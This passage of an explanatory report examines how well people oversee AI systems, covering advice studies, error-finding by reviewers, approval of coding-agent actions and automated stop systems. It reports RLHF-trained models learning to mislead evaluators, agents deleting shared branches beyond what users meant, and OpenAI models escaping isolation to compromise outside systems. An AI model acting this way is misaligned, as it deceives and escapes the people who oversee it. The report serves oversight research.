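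People found the chatbot much more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but donations did not differ significantly, averaging £26 with the chatbot, £28 with a human and £30 without advice. The study was too small to rule out a difference of several pounds, and only 64% of those who talked to a human believed that they had.

The chatbot may have had little effect because it adapted to the person it was advising. When Maier and colleagues asked the model directly how to split the money, it gave everything to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversation it suggested £37 on average, almost the same as the human advisers' £36. It also endorsed the person's plan in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. So the fund experiment's larger effect for AI may not apply to a chatbot that hasn't been told to promote anything. Such a chatbot could still fail to challenge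 a bad plan, but a donation experiment can't measure that because no donation amount is wrong.

### Advice people followed at home

Experiments that last a few minutes cannot show whether people act on a chatbot's advice later. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a longer trial by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, with 2,302 people from a representative British sample. Most participants talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships. A randomly chosen control group talked to it about hobbies.

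Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group. The higher figure is easy to overinterpret, because most people also reported following suggestions from a casual chat. Participants may have misremembered or given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. Some would have done the same thing without advice, such as going to bed earlier or updating a CV. But people were somewhat more likely to follow advice that had surprised them, which suggests that some were not just carrying out existing plans.

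The advice had no detectable lasting effect on well-being. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than those who had talked about hobbies, but this difference had disappeared by the follow-up. In both groups, people who followed the advice felt better than those who did not. This may be because people who are ready to make changes are more likely both to follow suggestions and to feel better. Symptoms of depression or anxiety worsened markedly in about 6–8% of each group.

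Financial advice can also change behaviour without a clear benefit. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026) describes a pension experiment in which participants responded substantially to a single AI recommendation. The recommendation mainly changed how much risk they took, and their performance did not robustly improve once the researchers accounted for that risk.

The British trial had no human advisers, so it cannot show whether people would have followed a friend's suggestions just as often. It also did not test whether they would reject bad advice, because a filter replaced potentially harmful messages before anyone saw them. Without the filter, only 22 participants would have received such a message.

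Luettgau and colleagues are concerned that people did not adjust how much they relied on the advice to the stakes. More than 60% reported following even high-stakes advice, a rate not clearly lower than for trivial suggestions. This would be a serious weakness if the advice were often wrong, but people gain more from following sound advice when the stakes are high.

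## People asked to find the faults in AI work

The people in the British trial had little reason to search a chatbot's advice for mistakes. AI developers pay reviewers to search for mistakes in AI output, and use their ratings and comments to train new models. These reviewers know the output may be wrong and usually have the source material in front of them, so their results are a favourable test of whether people can find faults in AI work as the work gets harder.

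### Producing, judging and explaining

Judging an answer is often easier than producing one. A hard sudoku can take an hour to solve, but anyone can check a finished one by looking at its 27 rows, columns and boxes. If the same were true of AI output in general, people could supervise systems doing work they could not do themselves. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, make this argument and compare it to the idea in computer science that some problems have solutions that are quick to verify but apparently slow to find.

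How much easier it is to judge work than to do it depends on the task. A reviewer can check a finished sudoku from the grid alone. But to find out whether a summary of a novel omits something important, the reviewer has to read the novel, which is most of the work of writing the summary.

Saunders and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, distinguished between producing an answer, telling whether an answer is flawed, and saying what the flaw is. Someone can tell that an answer is flawed without being able to say what the flaw is. Suppose a bookkeeper compares accounts prepared by an AI with the bank statement and finds that they show £400 too much cash. The bookkeeper knows that the accounts are wrong but not which of the 2,000 entries is wrong, and so can refuse to sign them but can't correct them or tell someone else what to correct.

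The researchers measured these abilities in language models. Larger models wrote better critiques, but the researchers found no clear sign that the models' ability to explain flaws was catching up with their ability to detect them. An AI assistant may therefore rate an answer as poor without giving a reason that a person can check. The person then has to take the rating on trust or ignore it.

### Flaws hidden in summaries

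Saunders and colleagues also tested whether AI-written critiques help people find faults. They asked paid labellers to list everything wrong with summaries of passages up to about 3,000 words long, with no time limit. Some summaries contained a flaw that their writers had deliberately hidden, which makes this a seeded-error test like the ones with doctors. Labellers working alone found the hidden flaw 27% of the time, and those who also saw eight AI-written critiques found it 45% of the time. Each figure has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The help did not noticeably lower the quality of the labellers' criticisms, since the summaries' writers considered 71% of them valid with help and 73% without.

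Even with help from an AI, labellers missed more than half of the hidden flaws in texts that take perhaps ten minutes to read. Most of the criticisms they submitted came from the AI's suggestions, and they edited only 15% of the suggestions they used.

Labellers found something to criticise in more than 85% of summaries by the weakest models and in less than 70% of those by the strongest. Some of that decline occurred because stronger models wrote better summaries. But when their summaries did have a flaw, AI critics also had more trouble describing it helpfully.

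The researchers also had models revise their summaries, because finding a flaw is only useful if someone can then fix it. Revisions based on a critique were better than revisions made without one only when the researchers first selected the best of several critiques. Small models hardly improved their summaries. Generating several revisions without any critique and keeping the best one may have worked even better, so critiques were not clearly the most efficient way to correct these summaries.

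### Training a model on human approval

In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and developers train the first model to produce outputs that the second scores highly. A wrong answer that looks right to a hurried rater gets as much reward as a right one. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this training makes errors harder to find.

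The researchers used two tasks with known answers. In the first, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second, a model wrote a program, and ten students experienced in Python had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run the program and write their own tests. Evaluators earned more for correct decisions and did not know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

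| Task and source of the reward | Wrong outputs that evaluators approved, before and after RLHF | Evaluators' overall error rate, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward from ratings on the same task | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Questions, reward from general chatbot ratings | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs, reward from two simple tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

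Evaluators approved the trained models' outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often, although the outputs were hardly more correct than before. In the first row, the evaluators' error detection rate fell from 59% to 35%, and their overall error rate rose to 58.5%, which is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing.

Evaluators worked at least as hard after RLHF as before, but the outputs they were checking had changed. Those checking answers used their full three minutes both times, and those checking programs spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests after RLHF. Before RLHF, a model defending a wrong answer might contradict itself or invent irrelevant evidence. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. The wrong programs also became harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, which the programs often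 passed. One program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 27% of the official ones. The program the model wrote for the same problem before RLHF passed 58% of the official tests, and its error was easy to locate.

The result for programs partly reflects the study's design. Wen and colleagues had too few human ratings of code to train on, so they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest official tests. They chose this reward because people in a pilot mostly wrote a few simple tests. It matched evaluators' judgements almost as well as evaluators matched each other, but the model was still learning to pass simple tests rather than to please people, so the question task is better evidence about human approval.

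The experiment's weakness is its three-minute time limit. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or somewhat under 4,000 words, which most people need about a quarter of an hour to read. Evaluators therefore had to rely on the model's argument and the quotations it selected, so the experiment provides little evidence about reviewers who read everything. The limit may be realistic for chatbot ratings, though, as anonymous users often spend only about a minute on them, according to Wen and colleagues.

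The models were also small ones from 2023, and developers have changed their methods since. When the researchers rewarded correctness instead of approval, the model misled people far less often, so the problem lay in what they rewarded. Similar complaints persist even where software does the grading. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives a commentator's impression, not a measurement, that a new OpenAI model is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted.

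### AI critics and invented faults

OpenAI tried to make human ratings more reliable by giving raters an AI critic. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to point out errors in code written by ChatGPT. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into the code and described each one, so the researchers knew what a good review should mention. The contractors also checked that an existing AI critic missed each bug at least some of the time.

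CriticGPT caught substantially more of these bugs than contractors who reviewed the code themselves. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code and took about 50 minutes per review. McAleese and colleagues attribute the contractors' lower score mainly to shorter reviews, then to unfamiliarity with particular software libraries and the difficulty of the bugs. On code with errors that ChatGPT made by itself, raters preferred the AI's critique to a human one 63% of the time.

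CriticGPT also reported nonexistent bugs and flagged trivial problems much more often than people did. When contractors started from its critique and could delete or add comments, their reviews contained fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT's alone, though still more than reviews by people working unaided. They caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT did alone, so they added little to the search. But they could recognise and remove some of its false reports, which is Saunders and colleagues' second ability applied to the critique instead of the code.

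A critic that makes more claims finds more real bugs but also reports more false ones. False reports are a bigger problem when the work is rarely wrong, and the main tests used code known to contain a bug. Suppose a critic flags 80% of faulty programs and 20% of sound ones. If half of all programs are faulty, four out of five warnings are right. If only one program in 20 is faulty, then out of every 1,000 programs the critic flags 40 of the 50 faulty ones and 190 of the 950 sound ones, so only about one warning in six is right. When an AI rarely makes mistakes, most warnings about its work would be false in the same way, and a reviewer who notices this may stop reading them.

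McAleese and colleagues ran a version of the critic on ChatGPT answers from ordinary training data, most of them not about code, that a first rater had called flawless. When the critic reported a problem, a person re-rated the answer with the critique at hand, and in 24% of these cases found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. When a second person re-rated "flawless" answers without a critique, this happened 6% of the time. The comparison is not quite fair, because the 24% covers only answers that the critic had flagged. The test does show that first raters had missed serious faults, and that about three-quarters of the critic's reports led to no large change in the rating.

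The study does not show that better critiques lead to better models. Testing this would have required training one model on ratings made with the critic and another on ratings made without it, which the researchers considered too expensive. They assumed that catching more bugs would improve the training data, but warned that an AI critic might introduce consistent biases of its own. The programs were short, and the researchers did not examine bugs spread across many lines.

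AI critics have since moved from short programs to whole research papers. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) examines papers produced by AI agents and concludes that an AI reviewer cannot be trusted on its own. A review that also considered the material behind each paper revealed three kinds of failure. A critic that reads only the finished text has difficulty judging it because it can't check the text against that material.

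### Choosing between research proposals

Unlike a bug, which can be demonstrated by running the code, a weak research proposal may look fine for a year, until somebody has carried it out. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether AI models can judge proposals for AI safety research, which aims to prevent harm from AI systems. AI companies may want to automate this research if AI development becomes too fast for human researchers to keep up.

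Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in groups of three, with each group answering the same question. Ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in AI safety scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers independently scored each group, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs. In each pair, one researcher had scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other, with strong confidence. The models had to identify the proposal that researcher preferred.

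The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the preferred proposal 60% of the time. The others scored as low as about 41%, and none could be distinguished from guessing, which would be right half the time. Scores given by researchers who had not taken part in the same discussion agreed with the benchmark in about 77% of cases. With only 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way, so the ranking of the models means little.

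Some of the models' errors had nothing to do with the research. Baig and colleagues found that reversing the order of two proposals could change a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the question, even though they were instructed not to focus on this. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Its overall score implies that it was right on only about four of the 18 pairs that answered the same question. When the researchers hid the question, models' accuracy on those 18 pairs rose by 17 points. Eighteen pairs is a very small sample, but if the bias is consistent, having several copies of the model vote would not remove it.

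The human benchmark is weaker than 77% suggests, because that figure covers only pairs chosen for a strong preference. Without that selection, and before discussion, researchers agreed with each other on 53% of pairs from the same group, barely above chance. A LessWrong commenter on *TASTE* argues that both the people and the models had too few resources to form a considered opinion. The schedule supports this for the people, since each researcher had about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion. Scoring still took researchers about 90 hours in total, for proposals that a model can generate in minutes.

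There is also no independent record of which proposals were good, so a model that disagrees with the researchers counts as wrong even if it has noticed something they missed. A laboratory that let one of these models select safety research would be relying on judgements that differ from experts' at least 40% of the time, even when the experts feel sure, and would have no quick way to find out which were right. People could not simply take over the job either, because their own first judgements agreed so little.

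Models do much better on tasks that can be judged by their results. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models and 24 human experts fixed research problems and measured how much computing their experiments needed to reach a given score. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much as the best expert attempts, although the confidence interval runs from only slightly more efficient than the experts to more than four times as efficient. Hall and Myers (2026) found a similar division in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, which compared AI models with the published work of a prominent political scientist. The latest models did better on study design, but usually not on the choice of research question.

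*IdeaTaste* (2026) used later publications instead of experts' opinions to judge AI proposals. Models read the literature up to 2025 and wrote proposals, which the researchers compared with what scientists in the same fields published in 2026. The proposals matched the broad directions of the published work but fell far behind in concrete approaches. However, this measure gives no credit to good ideas that nobody pursued in 2026.

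### A proof that nobody read

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026 that he had made with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function ζ, which is closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. It states that all zeros of ζ have real part ½, except the "trivial" zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on.

The proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Alpöge also posted a four-page note, but there was no paper to read, as Maier (2026) points out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*. Mathematicians accepted the proof within a day, although someone reading one line per second for eight hours a day would need about 590 days to get through the code.

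They could do so because it is a formal proof, which Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Each step has to follow from earlier ones by a fixed rule. A small program called the kernel checks every step and rejects the proof if any fails. It does not need to understand the argument. The models in Wen and colleagues' experiment could gain approval by sounding convincing, but a wrong step fails the kernel's check however elegant or persuasive it is.

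A program that checks proofs could contain a mistake. Breitner (2026) writes in *Riemann con leche* that AI models had become very good at finding bugs, and that 2026 brought a short spike of bugs in Lean's kernel and other proof checkers. Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit such a bug instead of writing a real proof. Breitner has not seen an agent try this without being asked to, but he wrote a new checker, con-leche, which comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof.

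Several checkers, written independently in different programming languages, accepted Alpöge's proof. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) lists the results for all 175,187 files of code. Sutherland ran the checks with Claude Code, so an Anthropic model helped verify another Anthropic model's work. This matters less than it would for a written review, because anyone can run the same checkers and get the same answer. According to *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026), dozens of people compiled the code themselves.

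### Whether the statement means what it should

A checker confirms that a proof establishes the statement written in the code, but people still have to confirm that this is the statement they want proved. Suppose someone wants a proof of Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but the code has "two odd numbers" instead of "two primes". The altered statement is easy to prove, since any even number is 1 plus an odd number. A checker would accept that proof, but Goldbach's conjecture would remain unproven.

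This part of the job was small enough for people to do. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive map of the code, shows that two files contain the whole claim and the other 175,185 serve to prove it. The formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis comes from Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described it more than a year before the proof. Experts had examined it carefully, and neither Alpöge nor Claude could have adjusted it to suit the proof. Two independent tools then confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's code was exactly this statement.

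The release also proves a generalisation of the hypothesis to related functions called Dirichlet L-functions, using its own formal statements. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through these statements clause by clause. They cover only zeros whose real part is strictly greater than 0, because some of these functions also have zeros with a real part of exactly 0. Writing "at least 0" instead would make the statement false, but this mistake would be harmless because the checkers would reject any attempted proof. A mistake that made a statement weaker than intended, for example by leaving out some of the zeros, would be dangerous because the checkers would accept a proof of the weaker statement.

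A theorem and its code sometimes do not match. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematics papers, about 45% of which came with Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, warns that AI-generated code needs several tests before "checked in Lean" means much, and that nobody had yet done these tests systematically for many of the papers. According to a passage of the post quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026) on Mastodon, the code for around 38 of 290 theorems does not state the paper's main result. One paper claims to prove a conjecture from 1960 in full, but the main theorem in its code is a lesser result from the same paper. OpenAI had never claimed that the code proved the full conjecture, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with checked code could easily have assumed that it did.

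### Why most decisions have no such checker

Proof checking works because mathematicians can state exactly what they want to know and fixed rules determine whether each step is valid. A bank deciding on a loan has neither, because "this applicant will repay" is a prediction that logic can't confirm in advance, and "this refusal is fair" has no agreed formal definition. In the trial with the farming cooperative, software could have confirmed that the analysis code did what it was meant to do, but it could not have determined whether large farms should count for more than small ones.

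Training a model to pass tests that capture only part of what people want can make its faults harder for people to find. The programming problems in Wen and colleagues' experiment had 34 official tests on average, and a program counted as correct if it passed all of them. Training a model on the two simplest tests produced programs that passed more of the evaluators' checks but were not much more likely to be correct.

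Software can fully check part of some decisions. For example, a simple program can confirm that an AI has added up a loan applicant's debts correctly, so the loan officer can spend the time judging whether those debts are a good reason to refuse the loan. That is still the kind of judgment the safety researchers had to make in ten minutes per proposal, and they initially agreed about half the time.

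## Approving and stopping AI agents

A risk score affects a loan only when a loan officer acts on it, but an AI agent can run commands, change files and send messages itself. A person supervising an agent can refuse permission before an action or halt the agent while it works. Once the agent is working, it continues unless that person intervenes in time.

Most of the evidence on how people use these powers comes from Claude Code, the agent in the farming-cooperative trial. Until August 2026, it asked for permission by default before running a command or changing a file. Users could answer each request, or switch to automatic approval and interrupt when they saw something wrong. Anthropic, which collected nearly all of these data, sells Claude Code and so has an interest in showing that the agent needs little supervision.

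### How often users approve

Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). By June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had also written rules that approve certain commands in advance, and many of these rules were so broad they covered almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks switched off.

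People approve fewer actions by hand as they gain experience. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users with fewer than 50 sessions chose full automatic approval about 20% of the time, rising to more than 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn is the agent's work between a user's message and the point where the agent next stops.

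An approval rate of 97% could reflect carelessness or good judgement. If one command in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of all commands.

### One dangerous command among the routine ones

Anthropic's engineers call it *approval fatigue* when people receive so many requests that they stop paying attention to what they approve. To test for it, the company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, Anthropic planted a clearly dangerous command in one permission request. The command would not run if the tester approved it. Anthropic also gave the same commands to *auto mode*, in which a separate AI check decides whether risky actions may go ahead.

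| | Automatic check blocked it | Automatic check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while the automatic check caught 89%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. This decline suggests fatigue, since people who couldn't recognise a dangerous command would miss it just as often at the start. However, testers who click quickly may also get through more requests, which would explain part of the decline.

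The testers would have added almost nothing to the check. They refused only 6 of the 116 commands it allowed, so using both would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The testers' own files were not at risk, and people may read a command more carefully when it could delete their work. But even if real users caught three times as many dangerous commands as these testers did, they would still miss more than half.

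### Watching instead of approving

Anthropic explains experienced users' behaviour more favourably. New users approve each step, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong, and they may also be better at judging when to intervene.

The higher interruption rate is consistent with this, but it has other possible causes. Users who switch to automatic approval can no longer refuse a request, so they have to object by interrupting the agent instead. The total number of objections may not have risen. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks that need more input, as Anthropic acknowledges. And the averages could combine people who approve everything without watching and people who watch closely and interrupt often.

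Many interruptions had little to do with catching mistakes. In a sample of 500,000, people interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases, and because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. In others, they already had the help they needed. If the 32% also holds for experienced users, they interrupted the agent to correct or inform it in about 3% of turns.

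Users' reactions to plans are better evidence that they still pay attention. Claude Code can present a plan before it starts work, and users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of permission requests. They seem much more willing to object to the direction of the work than to a single command. The 39% doesn't measure how often users catch errors, though, because they may reject a sound plan after changing their minds, or accept a faulty one.

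Longer tasks also make it more important to review the work as a whole. OpenAI argued in July 2026 that when an agent works for hours or days, checking individual actions is no longer enough to tell what they are meant to achieve together. A person who individually approves 200 sensible-looking commands may never ask whether the agent is still doing the right job.

But watching is enough only when someone can undo the damage. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the agent actions it sampled from software built on its models were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Interrupting the agent after such an action is too late. If an agent asked for permission only before irreversible actions, it would make over 99% fewer requests than if it asked before every action, and people might read the rest properly. But the agent would have to recognise irreversible actions reliably, and the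 0.8% figure is an AI model's estimate.

### Deciding what to build and how to build it

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined who made which decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. An AI model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed them to the user or the agent. Planning decisions concerned what to do, which approach to take and what counts as finished. Execution decisions concerned which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. A user's message typically led the agent to take about ten actions, and sometimes more than 100.

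It is often sensible for people to keep the important decisions and delegate the details. A shop owner who wants a web page with opening hours has no reason to care how the agent names its files. But examples that Anthropic adapted from its internal incident log show that an agent can also do serious damage through how it chooses to carry out a user's request. One user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning separate lines of work in a software project. The agent issued a command to delete branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. Another user asked an agent to cancel a job, and it tried to delete the one with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else.

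The 70% figure may also overstate people's influence on planning. In the farming-cooperative trial, the choice of outcome measure was a decision about the approach, and analysts usually chose the measure the agent recommended. If an agent recommends yield per hectare and the analyst agrees, one could reasonably attribute the decision to either.

Users can delegate more of the execution without losing control. Users whom the AI model rated as experts in the task set off about 12 actions per message, compared with five for novices. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 15% of the experts' sessions still ended in success backed by evidence such as passing tests, compared with 4% of the novices'. This comparison is partly circular, because the model judged expertise partly by whether the user corrected the agent, and corrections also help a session succeed.

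### How long it takes to stop a model

When thousands of agents work at once, nobody can approve each action. OpenAI assigned 10,000 agents to a single mathematical problem, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). The company also trains models through huge numbers of actions that no person reviews individually. In both cases, people have to rely on monitoring software and a way to halt the models.

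The news report summarises OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a November 2026 description of the company's safeguards. OpenAI trains its most advanced models without an internet connection and has teams of its strongest models continually test whether they can break out of their isolated environment. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the central system for halting research models, which stops their output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The models' output also stops if Control Room goes down. The stop works even if the researcher who wrote a program did not build one in.

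Repeated attempts to break out are better evidence of containment than a written policy, although OpenAI runs these tests on its own systems. The 35 seconds start when someone has decided to stop the model, so they leave out the earlier part of the response. Two incidents at OpenAI in 2026 show how much time can pass before a model stops.

In July, during an internal cybersecurity test, OpenAI's models got past the controls meant to isolate them. They compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face. On 4 July an internal service that the models were using became unstable and failed, and the next day staff began treating this as a security incident. The delay may be because outages usually have harmless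 causes. The sequence suggests that people noticed an effect of the models' behaviour before they understood what the models were doing.

Detection was much faster on 20 September, when an agent in training gained limited internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the job ran for about another two and a half hours. OpenAI then kept training and evaluation of its most capable models on hold until 1 October while it investigated.

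The slowest part of the September response therefore came after a person had started looking. If staff spent most of that time working out what the agent was doing and whether to stop it, a 35-second halt would have saved very little. If they had already decided to stop the job but struggled to shut it down, Control Room would have removed most of the delay. OpenAI now also stops a job automatically when monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. An automatic stop suits this case because the rule is simple and a false alarm mainly wastes computing time. It is harder to write a rule that detects when an agent has misunderstood "cancel my job".

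These incidents can't show how often unusual behaviour goes unnoticed, because OpenAI can publish only the cases it finds.

### When supervising agents makes people worse at it

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that supervising agents weakens the abilities it requires. Users must supervise the agent while pursuing their own goal, and plans, commands and results appear faster than they can read them. Frequent requests for approval then tire them. Over time, people who do less of the work themselves may also lose the skill to judge it, a risk that the colonoscopy study raised for doctors. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as an "irony of automation", because automating more of a task leaves the operator less prepared for the rare occasions when the system needs help.

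Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop. Developers may treat users' approvals as a sign of success and train their agents to get more of them. Tired users tend to approve confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, so this training could make agents produce more of both and further weaken supervision. Wen and colleagues found a related effect when they trained small models on human approval, but nobody has shown that the full loop occurs with agents.

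The proposed remedies include changes to the software:

- Users record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation.
- The agent works freely within set limits and asks for explicit approval only before consequential actions, ideally offering alternatives.
- Related actions appear together for review once a unit of work is complete.
- Software checks whatever does not require judgement.

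Employers would have to change how people work, too. Mitchell and colleagues suggest enforced breaks, shifts and regular practice without AI. They also say employers should stop rewarding people for sheer output and should not let anyone review work if they benefit from its approval. An employer could plant known errors to check whether reviewers are still paying attention, and respond to missed ones with a break, a different task or retraining. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this is a form of workplace surveillance and that managers could misuse the results in performance reviews.

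Evidence for these measures varies. Anthropic's experiment shows that planted errors can reveal a decline in attention that approval rates would not show. Medical trials in which people judged first had mixed results. Mitchell and colleagues drew on earlier research and did not test their measures together on people supervising agents.

One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they learned how far to trust search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise actions in the middle of a long plan. Many Claude Code users have adapted in one sense, by switching off approval requests, but this helps only if they watch the work in some other way.

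Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with another objection, that better explanations and records of the agent's work will solve the problem, but they point out that explanations can also increase misplaced trust. In the experiment with health proposals, screeners relied more on an AI's recommendation when it came with written reasons.

### Automatic limits instead of constant approval

Another response to fatigue is to rely less on people's attention. On this view, a person can control an agent without approving every action, as long as the agent stays within limits the person has set and can change. Software can apply those limits as strictly to the five-hundredth command as to the first. In Anthropic's experiment, the automatic check's performance did not decline in longer sessions. The check also receives only the user's messages and the agent's actions, so the agent's explanations cannot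 influence it. Anthropic therefore opposes rules that would require a person to approve every action, and thinks regulators should ask whether people can monitor agents and intervene.

Weaker evidence from real use points the same way. Anthropic looked for serious harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested in sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found them in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have given the agent different work. Another limitation is that an AI model graded the harm.

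The automatic check also makes mistakes. In an earlier test, it missed 17% of 52 real cases where an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent evaluation that used deliberately ambiguous tasks, found a significantly higher miss rate than Anthropic had reported.

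In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to the action. An attentive user has an advantage in such cases because they know what they meant by an instruction like "clean up old branches", which the software has to infer. Some of the 52 cases were in the test because an employee had refused the action. Anthropic says auto mode should not replace careful human review when an agent works on high-stakes infrastructure.

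Automatic limits also shift some control from the user to the developer. Auto mode comes with more than 20 rules about what to block, which users can change or add to. Users who never open the settings rely on Anthropic's judgement of what is dangerous. In August 2026 Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans, so many users will have these rules without having chosen them.

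Mitchell and colleagues also want set limits and automatic checks, so the two positions overlap. Their concern about people losing skill still applies when an automatic check refers a decision to a person. For example, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval if auto mode blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in one session. By then the agent has repeatedly tried to do things it should not, and the user may not have looked at a command for hours. An employer could test this handover by planting a dangerous command among the first approval requests afterward.

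## How the law tests whether a human really decided

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives everyone the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. A company can make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly agreed. The company must then offer safeguards, which normally include the right to have a human step in and the right to contest the decision. The person can also demand meaningful information about the logic behind the decision.

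The word "solely" gives companies a reason to add a human step. Suppose software rejects a loan application and a bank employee clicks "confirm" without opening the file. If that click made it a human decision, the applicant would lose these protections even though the employee had contributed nothing. European regulators' guidance therefore says that human involvement must be more than symbolic and must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision, according to *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a commentary on Dutch case law (Metikoš, 2023).

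### A credit score that counted as the decision

SCHUFA, a German company, scores how likely people are to repay a loan and supplies the scores to banks and other businesses. A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the court papers call OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the company what data it held on her and told it to erase some that she considered wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions.

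The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) rejected this defence in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. In the court's view, "decision" is broad enough to include the result of a calculation, and SCHUFA plainly made that calculation automatically. The score also affected people significantly because, according to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a consumer's loan application when the score was too low.

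The CJEU was also worried about a gap in the law. If the law treated only the bank as making a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank could not, because it generally doesn't know how SCHUFA arrived at it.

The court based its ruling on how much the score mattered in practice, which is close to what this report calls AI influence. It did not matter whether anyone at the bank had read OQ's file, or that the bank had formal authority to ignore the score. Scoring of this kind is still allowed, but only under one of the exceptions in Article 22 and with the safeguards that go with it.

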